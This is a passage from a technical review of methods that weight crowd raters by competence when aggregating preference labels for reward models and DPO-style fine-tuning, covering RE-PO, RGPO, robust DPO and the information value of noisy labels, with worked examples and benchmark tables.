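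BBQ's large gains were all on images. On HUMAINE, the largest dataset of language-model comparisons, it improved on a Bradley–Terry model that treats all raters alike by only 0.2 percentage points. Methods differed much less in agreement over the whole ranking than in agreement on the top item. BBQ had the highest Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings) on five of the eight datasets and the second highest on the other three, but it never led the Bradley–Terry model by more than about 0.023.

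In IHQ, screening the raters helped more than modelling their quality. The screened raters had passed tests of colour vision and contrast, and they gave almost the same number of labels as the unscreened raters. Treating the screened raters as equals gave 98.9% agreement on the top item, while BBQ reached only 61.9% with the unscreened ones. Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. BBQ could only give their labels less weight, whereas Crowd-BT and BoRaEM could in principle reverse them. Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and employed two of the researchers, paid for the study behind IHQ.

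The Crowd-BT column needs some caution because Aczel and colleagues used a simplified implementation from Google Research. It updates scores the way chess ratings are updated, instead of using Chen and colleagues' alternating method. It took about 15 minutes on HUMAINE, compared with a few seconds for BBQ, and didn't converge with only one or two raters. The poor result on HUMAINE may therefore come from this implementation rather than from Crowd-BT's formula.

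BBQ also estimates how uncertain each reward is. Aczel and colleagues simulated two equally good items and raters who chose between them at random. The items' 99% intervals failed to overlap, falsely indicating a difference, in slightly under 1% of trials with BBQ and Crowd-BT and in about 0.1% with the equal-rater model.

Neither paper tests the other's algorithm, so a developer has to choose between BBQ and BoRaEM based on the mistakes the raters are likely to make. BBQ suits raters who are mostly competent but sometimes click without looking. BoRaEM suits raters who differ in how well they judge close pairs, and it can also learn from adversaries who reliably pick the worse option.

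### Answers that appear only once

All these tests reuse items across comparisons. Each face or passage appears in roughly 50 comparisons, and each language model in HUMAINE appears in thousands. In a preference dataset for fine-tuning, an answer usually appears in only one pair, because the developer writes or generates just two answers to each question for raters to compare.

Giving every answer its own reward then no longer links the raters. If each pair has one label, the most probable solution makes every rater perfect and puts an infinite reward gap in favour of whichever answer the rater chose. If each pair has several labels, the model with β has one free reward gap per pair. This is essentially GLAD, which gives every item its own difficulty, so the developer must again compare raters on the pairs they share.

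A reward model predicts rewards from the text of the answers, so a label on one question changes the predicted rewards on others. Raters who labeled different questions can then be compared. Shejole and colleagues leave this extension to future work, in which they hope to learn how much each feature of an item matters while also detecting spammers.

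## Fine-tuning a language model on labels weighted by competence

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and many don't record who gave it. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for example, stores one preferred and one rejected answer for each of about 170,000 pairs, without rater identities. Few public datasets have several labels per pair, so Huang and colleagues tested their method on only two. One of them, HelpSteer2, also lacks rater identities.

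When only one rater has labeled a question, a developer can check the label against the prediction of a reward model trained on labels for other questions. A label that contradicts a confident prediction is suspect, and a rater who gives many such labels is probably less competent than one who gives few.

### Deep Crowd-BT

*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) applied this idea to video games, where raters compare two short clips of play. Its model, *Deep Crowd-BT*, keeps the Crowd-BT formula but uses one neural network to predict the reward from what happens in the clip and another to predict η, the probability that a label agrees with the true preference. Crowd-BT gives each rater a single η, whereas the second network computes one for every label from the rater's identity, the votes of any other raters on the same pair, and the reward network's prediction.

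Training starts by treating every label as almost certainly correct, with η close to 0.99, so that the reward network learns something before its predictions affect the raters' scores. The algorithm then improves the reward network and the network for η in turn.

Zhang and Kashima tested Deep Crowd-BT on four Atari games with 2,500 simulated raters, who were right 70% of the time on average and labelled at most 20 pairs each. On two games, its rewards led to better play than those from majority votes or a plain Bradley–Terry fit. On the other two, majority voting reached about the same final score but took longer.

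It is less clear which part of the model helped. On the game Seaquest, ignoring the other raters' votes made little difference, but ignoring the reward network's prediction as well made the results much worse. On Breakout, the version that ignored both, which is ordinary Crowd-BT with a reward network, did slightly better than the full model. Each simulated rater was also equally likely to err on easy and hard pairs, so the test couldn't show whether a separate η for each label helps with real raters, who find some pairs harder than others.

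### A weight for every label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use a similar method to fine-tune language models. They first called it Latent Collective Preference Optimization. It returns to one η per rater and needs no separate reward model, because the language model being trained makes the prediction. DPO's formula turns the model's probabilities into an implied reward gap, and the logistic function turns that gap into $P$, the predicted probability of the preference that the label expresses. The probability that the label is correct is then

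$$w = \frac{P\,\eta_k}{P\,\eta_k + (1-P)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Suppose a rater with η = 0.8 prefers an answer that the model gives only a 30% chance of being better. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the other term in the denominator is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So $w$ is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and the label is still more likely to be right than wrong. It would be more likely to be wrong only if the model gave the answer less than a 20% chance.

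This is the weighted vote again, with the model's prediction as a second vote. Multiplying the rater's odds of 4 to 1 for the answer by the model's odds of 3 to 7 gives 12 to 7. As in Crowd-BT, a label is "correct" if it matches a verdict drawn from the Bradley–Terry model.

The algorithm is a form of EM. After computing $w$ for each label, it trains the language model on the loss

$$-w \log \sigma(d) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-d)$$

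where $d$ is the implied gap in favour of the answer the rater chose. It then sets each rater's η to the average $w$ of that rater's labels. In practice it works in small batches and moves η only a tenth of the way towards the new average each time.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the gap has size $w - P$. In the example, the label pulls the gap in its own direction with strength 0.33, compared with 0.70 under plain DPO. If the model gives the chosen answer only a 5% chance, the strength drops to 0.12, whereas under plain DPO it rises to 0.95.

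Cao and colleagues write that when $w$ is close to zero, the loss reverses the direction of training and moves the model towards the true preference. With DPO's loss, this can't happen for a rater with η above one half, because $w$ is then always larger than $P$. A wrong label still moves the model away from the true preference, but so weakly that correct labels on similar questions can easily outweigh it.

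When a dataset has no rater identities, Cao and colleagues assign all its labels to one imaginary rater, whose η is the average over the real ones. This loses information. Suppose half the labels come from raters with η = 0.95 and half from raters with η = 0.55. If the model gives the chosen answer a 30% chance, a label from the better group gets a weight of 0.89 and a label from the weaker group gets 0.34. Without identities, both labels get a weight of 0.56.

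### Results with and without rater identities

Cao and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the fine-tuned model wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. On data built from UltraFeedback's questions, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. RE-PO also improved most results for three alternatives to DPO, but for one of them on Mistral, simple label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better.

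These gains come from giving less weight to labels that are improbable under the model, not from distinguishing between raters, since the data didn't identify the raters and there was only one η.

MultiPref does identify its raters, so each could have a separate η. On this dataset, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. These gains are about as large as those on data without rater identities. Cao and colleagues don't report a run on MultiPref with a single shared η, so it's unclear from their results whether knowing who gave each label helped.

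The size of the largest gain also depends on two settings. With the starting η at 0.9 and the update rate at 0.1, Mistral reached 35.5%. With seven other combinations, it reached between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above DPO's 28.5%. Cao and colleagues say that performance improved consistently across their settings, but with the two slowest update rates the raw win rate was 27.8% and 27.2%, below DPO's 28.6%. They compared the settings on the benchmark they used for the main results, so the seven-point gain may be larger than a developer should expect on new data.

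### How the model confirms its own mistakes

Cao and colleagues prove that each rater's estimated η converges to the true value from any starting point if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the true ones. With only two raters, here a rater and the model, many combinations of accuracies fit the same agreement rate, but calibration makes the model's accuracy known. For example, if the rater agrees with the model on 74% of pairs, and the model is 90% confident on every pair and right 90% of the time, η must be 0.8.

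If the model's confidence is wrong, the rater's score will be wrong too. Suppose the model is still right on 90% of pairs but its stated confidence is 99%. The same 74% agreement then gives η = 0.74, because some of the model's errors are counted as the rater's. If the model's stated confidence is only 75%, the rater looks almost perfect, with η = 0.98.

A taste shared by many raters does more damage. Suppose most raters prefer longer answers, and the model has learned from them to give the longer answer a 90% chance on every pair. If the longer answer is better on 60% of pairs, a careful rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with the model on only 58%, which gives η = 0.6. A rater who always picks the longer answer gets η = 1. When the careful rater correctly prefers a short answer, the label gets a weight of 0.14 and pulls the gap with a strength of 0.04, compared with 0.90 under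 plain DPO. The model therefore keeps its preference for length, because it learns little from the rater who could correct it.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels too much confidence, but argue that their starting models already had good preferences. With DPO, however, those preferences don't enter $P$ directly. Training normally starts with the model identical to the reference model, so every implied gap is zero and every $P$ is 50%. This makes $w$ equal to η for every label, so a rater's labels initially provide no information about the rater's competence. The model can help distinguish right labels from wrong ones only after it has started learning from them. SimPO and CPO, two alternatives without a reference model, do use the starting model's own probabilities.

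The model can also memorise a wrong label if it trains on the data more than once. $P$ then rises because of the label it is supposed to check. A developer could avoid this by scoring each label with a copy of the model trained only on other labels, but this would require training several copies.

When Cao and colleagues reversed labels at random, the estimated η closely followed the true rate. Random reversals are the easiest errors for this method, though, because they have no pattern for the model to learn.

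Using a separate model as the judge removes some of the circularity. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model on some of the human labels and use it to label the remaining pairs. They weight each new label by $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the small model's confidence in its choice. This weight estimates the model's advantage over guessing on that pair, based on its own confidence. A label with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.9, and one with 55% confidence has a weight of 0.1.

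They report that a model trained this way from 20% of the human labels outperformed one trained with standard DPO on all of them. The small model hasn't seen human labels on the pairs it judges, so it can't have memorised them, but it can learn a taste shared by the raters who gave its training labels. The comparison came from a single training run and used a reward model as the judge, which may share some of the small model's preferences.

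### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

If a dataset has several votes per pair, the reliability of its labels can be estimated by comparing the raters' votes, without using the model being trained. Huang and colleagues do this in *Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization* (RGPO). They first run the Dawid–Skene algorithm to estimate the raters' confusion matrices and the most probable verdict on each pair. They then drop pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie and train on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

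To compute the weight, they take only the raters who picked a side and count each vote in proportion to the rater's reliability score. If the votes for one answer make up a share $s$ of the total, the consistency of the pair is

$$c = 1 + s\log_2 s + (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 for an even split. The pair's loss in DPO is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{c}{\tau} + 1\right)$$

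where τ is a constant that they normally set to 1.

These weights are never below 0.5, because $c$ is never negative, though Huang and colleagues describe them only as lying between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, the highest possible weight is 0.88. Four equally reliable raters produce that weight when they are unanimous, 0.59 when they split three to one and 0.50 when they split evenly. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of an inconsistent pair is a question about keeping food warm, on which four raters split two to two. If this pair enters training with a weight of about 0.5, it counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

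An appendix mentions normalising the output to the range 0 to 1. If this means a further rescaling, evenly split pairs would have no effect on training, which would make the method considerably different. The reported results fit the formula without rescaling better, since the weights were much higher than when using $c$ directly.

The reliability scores have a limited effect on these weights. A rater who ignores the answers and picks one of the three verdicts at random scores 1/3, because each row of the confusion matrix is the same. The average score on MultiPref is 0.646, so a guesser's vote still counts about half as much as an average rater's. The weighted vote based on log-odds would give it zero weight. Leaving out tie votes is another problem, because two votes for one answer and two for a tie give the same weight as four votes for that answer, provided the algorithm doesn't classify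 the pair as a tie.

The scores also depend on how close in quality the two answers in each of a rater's pairs were, although Huang and colleagues claim to account for difficulty. Suppose two equally competent raters both follow the Bradley–Terry model, and their pairs have reward gaps of either 0.2 or 3. If 80% of the first rater's pairs have the larger gap, that rater picks the better answer 87% of the time. If only 20% of the second rater's pairs do, that rater picks it 63% of the time. Their confusion matrices would make the first rater look much more competent, even if they were computed using the true verdicts.

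### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, using the raters' judgments of helpfulness. The table gives their win rates with DPO, in percent. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user questions that also uses a language model as the judge.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
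| Llama-3-8B | None | 31.61 | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | MultiPref, DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | MultiPref, DPO with RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.95 | 28.78 | 35.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2, DPO with RGPO | 29.40 | 31.82 | 36.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 43.28 | 49.12 | 74.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiPref, DPO | 49.73 | 50.82 | 78.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiPref, DPO with RGPO | 51.17 | 51.95 | 77.10 |
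| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2, DPO | 40.31 | 44.34 | 74.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2, DPO with RGPO | 39.83 | 46.42 | 76.90 |

RGPO improved the length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. Two of Qwen's other scores fell slightly. Fine-tuning with DPO on HelpSteer2 mostly made the models worse. On AlpacaEval's raw win rate, RGPO recovered a small part of that loss for Llama and none of it for Qwen.

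RGPO's gains were largest with SimPO. On MultiPref, RGPO raised Qwen's length-controlled win rate from 73.09% to 80.05%. On HelpSteer2, SimPO without RGPO lowered Llama's raw win rate from 31.61% to 12.31%. Adding RGPO raised it to 25.60%, still below the rate without fine-tuning.

HelpSteer2 is a doubtful test of whether modelling raters' competence helps. Because the dataset has no rater identities, Huang and colleagues treated the position of each label in the list as a rater. About 1,000 people labelled the dataset, and "rater 1" is whichever of them comes first in the list for a given pair. The six positions' scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that the positions capture real differences in quality. But the later positions exist only for pairs with more labels. If those pairs are more contested, the scores would differ even if the same people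 filled every position.

Ablations of RGPO on MultiPref with Llama help to separate the effects of its two parts, Dawid–Skene and the weights. Dawid–Skene alone raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.55% to 37.48%. The weights alone raised it only to 35.77%, and lowered the Arena-Hard score from 43.70% to 42.50%. Both together gave a win rate of 38.30%. Making the weights nearly equal did not lower the win rate. With τ = 3, the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66, and the win rate was 39.08%, though the Arena-Hard score was 1.4 points lower than with τ = 1. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how Dawid–Skene selects and labels the pairs.

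Dawid–Skene also changes how many pairs remain. Simple aggregation, which counts all raters equally, classified 12.3% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 29.0% for Dawid–Skene. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 11.7% to 31.9%. Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs for which simple aggregation had forced a winner. That is plausible, but nothing in the algorithm requires a "tie" to mean equal quality. It sorts the pairs into three groups that explain the votes, and one of these groups can collect pairs on which raters simply disagree.

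RGPO drops ties, so it trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs, 19% fewer than the 9,177 used for plain DPO. That difference is enough to explain the 19% less time per pass through the data that Huang and colleagues report, though they credit the method with making training more efficient.

Dropping contested pairs might also explain much of the improvement in the win rates. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with removing labels that raters had marked as unsure, which gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.08% but removed only 4% of the labels. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating competence.

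### Losses that need only one flip rate

A developer who has only one label per pair and doesn't know which rater gave it can still correct for noise by assuming that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped. The simplest correction is *conservative DPO*, a form of label smoothing that gives the observed label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this biases the loss, and propose subtracting the opposite label's loss instead:

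$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$$

When a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random, the $\ell(-d)$ terms cancel, and this loss equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

Suppose a pair has a true gap of 2, so that 88% of clean labels favour the better answer. If 20% of labels are reversed, that share falls to 73%. With many labels, plain DPO would settle on a gap of 0.99. Conservative DPO would shrink the gap further, to 0.56, while robust DPO would recover the true gap. Conservative DPO can prevent a model from becoming too confident, but it doesn't undo the effect of the reversed labels.

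Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model's average reward can fall short of the best possible. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

where $D$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of labels. To keep the same bound, a dataset with flip rate ε needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as a clean one. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The result assumes that ε is known, that the log-probabilities are a linear function of fixed features of the answers, and that the starting model's answers cover those features well. For neural networks in general, their bound on the error in the parameters doesn't shrink to zero as labels accumulate.

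In principle, a developer who knows the raters could use a separate ε for each one in the same formula, but the loss must then also give less weight to poor raters. At ε = 0.45 the denominator is 0.1, so each label from a rater who is almost guessing would affect the model about ten times as much as a label from a perfect rater. Multiplying each rater's loss by $(1-2\varepsilon_k)^2$ would correct this.

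The table compares how strongly one label moves the reward gap in the label's direction, with ε = 0.2 or, for RE-PO, η = 0.8.

| Model's probability for the label | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |

Robust DPO strengthens the pull of every label, including wrong ones. It relies on enough correct labels on similar pairs to cancel out the wrong ones. If each pair has only one label and the model can memorise it, wrong labels are not cancelled out, and the pull never falls below 0.33 however large the gap becomes. Conservative DPO stops at a probability of 80%, which protects it from this kind of overfitting.

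RE-PO has the opposite tendency, because a label's influence fades as the model grows more certain that the label is wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) makes this a formal condition for robustness, requiring that a reversed label's influence shrink to zero as the model's reward for the wrongly rejected answer grows. The paper proves that Dr. DPO, an earlier robust variant, fails the condition, and proposes *Hölder-DPO*, which meets it without needing to know the flip rate. But the Hölder-DPO loss will also ignore a correct label if the model is confidently wrong.

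Cao and colleagues compared most of these methods on the data built from UltraFeedback's questions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

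Robust DPO did worse than plain DPO on both models, even though it had matched training on clean data in Chowdhury and colleagues' own test, which reversed 40% of labels at random. The comparison comes from RE-PO's developers, who tuned their own method carefully, but there are also reasons to expect robust DPO to struggle outside tests like Chowdhury's, because real errors are rarely random and the true flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, but a value that is too high can make the loss push the gap between two answers up without limit. If the true rate is 10%, about 80.5% of labels favour the better answer on a pair with a gap of 2. An assumed rate of 20% allows for at most 80%, so the loss keeps increasing the gap.

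## How much one label tells, given who gave it

Weighting raters by competence makes sense only if one rater's label can be more informative than another's. The difference can be measured with *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number, in this case the reward gap Δ of a pair.

Suppose $n$ raters of the same kind label a pair, and each of them favours answer 1 with probability $P$. The share of votes for answer 1 varies around $P$ with a variance of $P(1-P)/n$. Dividing an error in this share by the slope $P'$ of the curve that connects $P$ to the gap gives the error in the gap. The estimated gap therefore has a variance of about $P(1-P)/(nP'^2)$, and each label adds

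$$I(\Delta) = \frac{P'(\Delta)^2}{P(\Delta)\,\big(1-P(\Delta)\big)}$$

to the inverse of that variance.

Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the slope of the curve is $P(1-P)$, so the information from one label is $\sigma'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. This is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. With 100 labels on a pair with a gap of 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is $1/\sqrt{100 \times 0.197}$, or 0.23. When the gap is large, each label carries less information about its size, because nearly all the labels agree whatever the exact size is.

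With many items, the information from all the labels forms a matrix. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses this matrix to bound the error of the estimated rewards, because the matrix reflects both which items raters compared and how far apart the items are.

### The value of a label under flip noise

Take a perfect rater to be one who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and never flips a label. For a rater with flip rate ε, let $b = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. The probability of a vote for answer 1 is then $\tfrac12 + b(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12)$, and the information becomes

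$$I(\Delta) = \frac{b^2\,\sigma'(\Delta)^2}{\tfrac14 - b^2\left(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

At a gap of zero, this is $b^2/4$, compared with 1/4 for a perfect rater, so each label carries $b^2$ times as much information as a perfect rater's. On pairs so clear-cut that only a flip can produce a wrong label, the rater's accuracy $p$ is 1 − ε, so $b$ equals $2p - 1$, the advantage over guessing in the agreement formula.

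A rater who flips 10% of labels has $b = 0.8$ and $b^2 = 0.64$, while one who flips 35% has $b = 0.3$ and $b^2 = 0.09$. On close pairs, one label from the first rater therefore gives about as much information as seven from the second.

The *effective sample size* of a dataset is the number of labels from perfect raters that would carry the same information. For close pairs, it is the sum of $b^2$ over all labels, provided the developer weights them correctly. A thousand labels from the first rater are equivalent to 640 perfect labels, and a thousand from the second are equivalent to 90. The error bound for robust DPO contains the same factor, written as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

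In the model of Aczel and colleagues, $b$ is the share of labels that are real judgments rather than guesses. Because the information in the labels scales with $b^2$, careless labels reduce it by more than their share. If $b$ is 0.8, a fifth of the labels are guesses, but the labels lose 36% of their information. The extra loss occurs because the developer doesn't know which labels were guesses. A developer who could remove the guesses would keep 80% of the information.

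By these values, if the rater who flips 35% of labels charges 10 cents per label, the rater who flips 10% is the better buy at up to 71 cents. Generating the answers and training on them also cost money, which favours the more accurate rater further. If they add 5 cents to each label, the break-even price rises to about $1.02.

The careful rater's advantage is larger on clear-cut pairs. At a gap of 3, one label from this rater gives as much information about the gap as 14 from the other. We learn the size of a large gap mainly from how rarely raters pick the worse answer. A perfect rater picks it 5% of the time at this gap, and even a 10% flip rate raises that to 14%, so most of the labels favoring the worse answer are then flips.

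The agreement formula gives the value of a label without an answer key. For two equally competent raters judging clear-cut pairs, $b^2 = 2A - 1$, where $A$ is the rate at which they agree. Even perfect raters disagree on close pairs, so $2A - 1$ is a lower limit when some of the pairs are close. On MT-bench, raters agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, which would make a label worth at least 0.62 of a perfect one. Shared errors would make this estimate too high.

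### What knowing the raters adds

A developer who doesn't know which rater is which has to treat all the labels alike. To see what this costs, score each label +1 if it favours answer 1 and −1 otherwise. On a close pair, the labels of a rater with advantage $b$ average $b\Delta/2$ and have a variance of about 1. If the developer adds up the labels with weights $w$, the value of one label is

$$\frac{\left(\overline{w\,b}\right)^2}{\overline{w^2}}$$

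where a bar means the average over all labels. Equal weights give $(\overline{b})^2$. The best weights are proportional to $b$, and they give $\overline{b^2}$.

Suppose half the labels come from raters with $b = 0.8$ and half from raters with $b = 0.2$. The average of $b$ is 0.5, so with equal weights a label is worth $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of a perfect one on average. The average of $b^2$ is $(0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34$, so with the best weights a label is worth 0.34 on average, or 36% more. Ten thousand labels are therefore worth 2,500 perfect ones if the developer weights all raters equally, and 3,400 if the developer knows which raters belong to which group and weights them optimally.

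The difference of 0.09 is the variance of $b$ among the raters. If every rater had $b = 0.5$, knowing each rater's $b$ would add nothing. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) defines both averages, calling $\overline{b}$ the average reliability of a crowd and $\overline{b^2}$ its collective reliability.

The gain is largest when a few raters are good and many guess. If a tenth of the raters are perfect and the rest guess, the values are 0.01 and 0.10, a tenfold difference. Karger and colleagues prove a similar result for questions with a right answer. In the worst case, the number of labels needed per question grows with $1/(\overline{b^2})^2$ under majority voting and with $1/\overline{b^2}$ under their weighted method.

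When each rater answers only a few questions, the number of labels the weighted method needs also grows with $1/(\overline{b^2})^2$, so its advantage disappears. Karger and colleagues asked 28 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated the crowd's collective reliability at 0.175. Their weighted method began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per question, rather than the five their theory implied.

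The formula for the value of a label also shows how errors in the estimated competence reduce the gain. Suppose the developer uses estimates of $b$ as weights, and their errors average zero and have a variance of $s^2$. The value of a label falls from $\overline{b^2}$ to

$$\frac{\left(\overline{b^2}\right)^2}{\overline{b^2} + s^2}$$

In the mixed pool, this equals 0.25, the value for equal weights, when $s$ is 0.35. If each rater's estimate comes from $n$ clear-cut test questions, $s^2$ is about $0.66/n$, so with five questions per rater the developer would do slightly worse than with equal weights.

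Pulling each estimate towards the pool's average prevents this loss. It works best to keep a fraction $0.09/(0.09 + s^2)$ of each rater's distance from the average, which is 41% with five test questions and 73% with twenty. The table shows the gain over equal weights in the mixed pool.

| Test questions per rater | Estimates used as they are | Estimates pulled towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2% | 15% |
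| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 20 | 24% | 26% |
| 100 | 33% | 34% |
| Competence known exactly | 36% | 36% |

Estimating competence instead from agreement between raters usually gives larger errors for the same number of labels. If some raters share a taste, the estimates are also biased.

### Consistent raters and the size of the gap

For a rater with deliberateness β, the slope of the curve is $\beta\sigma'(\beta\Delta)$ and the variance of a label is $\sigma'(\beta\Delta)$. The information is therefore

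$$I(\Delta) = \beta^2\,\sigma'(\beta\Delta)$$

On close pairs, the information in one label is about $\beta^2/4$, so $\beta^2$ has the same role as $b^2$. A label from a rater with β = 0.5 carries a quarter as much information as one from a perfect rater, and a label from a rater with β = 3 carries nine times as much as the perfect rater's. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) divides the gap by a noise level in its model, so β is the inverse of that level. The information in a label therefore falls with the square of the noise level, as it does when someone averages repeated measurements.

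For larger gaps, a higher β can reduce the information. At a gap of 1, the information is 0.20 for β = 1, 0.41 for β = 3 and 0.005 for β = 10. The information at this gap peaks at about β = 2.4, where the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time. The table compares these raters with the two who flip labels.

| Rater | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no flips | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
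| β = 3, no flips | 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| β = 10, no flips | 10.5 | 0.005 | Almost 0 |
| β = 1, 10% flips | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| β = 1, 35% flips | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

At a gap of 1, the rater with β = 10 names the worse answer about once in 22,000 labels, so a single label is enough to show which answer is better. But contrary labels are so rare that the developer can't tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 2. This rater is most useful on close pairs, and a chain of close comparisons can show how far apart two very different answers are.

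Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a noisy person's choices can reveal everything about the reward even when a perfectly rational person's choices would reveal nothing. Suppose a developer has several hypotheses about the reward, and the first of two options is better under all of them. A perfectly rational person always picks the first option, so their choices don't distinguish the hypotheses. A person with a finite β picks it more often when the gap in reward is larger, so how often they pick it helps distinguish hypotheses that imply different gaps. The proof assumes the developer knows the person's exact choice probabilities, which in practice would take many choices to estimate.

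Chan and colleagues also found in small simulated decision problems that a moderately noisy person revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. This advantage depended on modelling the person's mistakes correctly. When they treated people with other biases, such as short-sightedness, as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than the developer's initial guess.

### Why the number of raters matters

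The formulas for flips and deliberateness assume that the mistakes are new at every label, whereas low knowledgeability, in the model of Agnihotri and colleagues, makes a rater's mistakes persist. With $M$ raters who give $n$ labels each, the earlier formula for the variance of an estimated feature weight becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{4}{n} + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

for close pairs that differ by one unit of that feature, when β = 1. The 4 is the inverse of the 0.25 that one label contributes, and $1/(M\lambda^2)$ is the floor that remains however large $n$ becomes.

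In effective sample size, $n$ labels from one rater are worth $n/(1 + n/4\lambda^2)$ perfect labels about that weight, which is always less than $4\lambda^2$. The limit is four perfect labels for a rater with $\lambda = 1$, even after labelling a million pairs, and 64 for a rater with $\lambda = 4$.

Suppose a developer can pay for 40,000 labels from raters with λ = 4. The effective sample size is about 9,700 if 200 raters give 200 labels each, and about 30,500 if 2,000 raters give 20 each. Using ten times as many raters therefore roughly triples the effective sample size, provided that all the raters have the same competence and the developer knows it. When competence varies, 20 labels per rater may be too few to estimate it well, so the developer has to weigh poorer estimates of competence against the lower floor that comes with more raters.

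Adding raters helps less if their errors are similar. If any two raters' errors about the weight have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate can't fall below $0.1/\lambda^2$. At λ = 4, the whole dataset can't be more informative about that weight than 640 perfect labels, however many raters there are. A weak taste that most raters share can therefore harm the estimate more than a lot of careless clicking does.

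### Experiments that add noise to labels

Researchers can test some of these results by corrupting a known share of the labels and measuring how much worse the trained model gets. Most datasets already contain errors, so "no noise" here means no added noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimated error rate of 25–30% for HH-RLHF. If the existing and added errors are both random flips, their values of $b$ multiply, so adding 10% flips still reduces the value of a close-pair label to 0.64 of its previous value.

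In an early experiment of this kind, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant. They found that noise did little harm at first and much more once over 40% of the labels were flipped. The effective sample size explains this pattern fairly well. Flipping 10% of the labels removes 36% of the information, while going from 30% to 40% removes three quarters of what is left. A model trained on a large dataset can lose the first third of the information without much effect.

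At 45% noise, the fine-tuned model still beat its starting point more than half the time, although a label with a 45% chance of being randomly flipped is worth only a hundredth of a perfect one. With completely random labels, the model did worse than its starting point.

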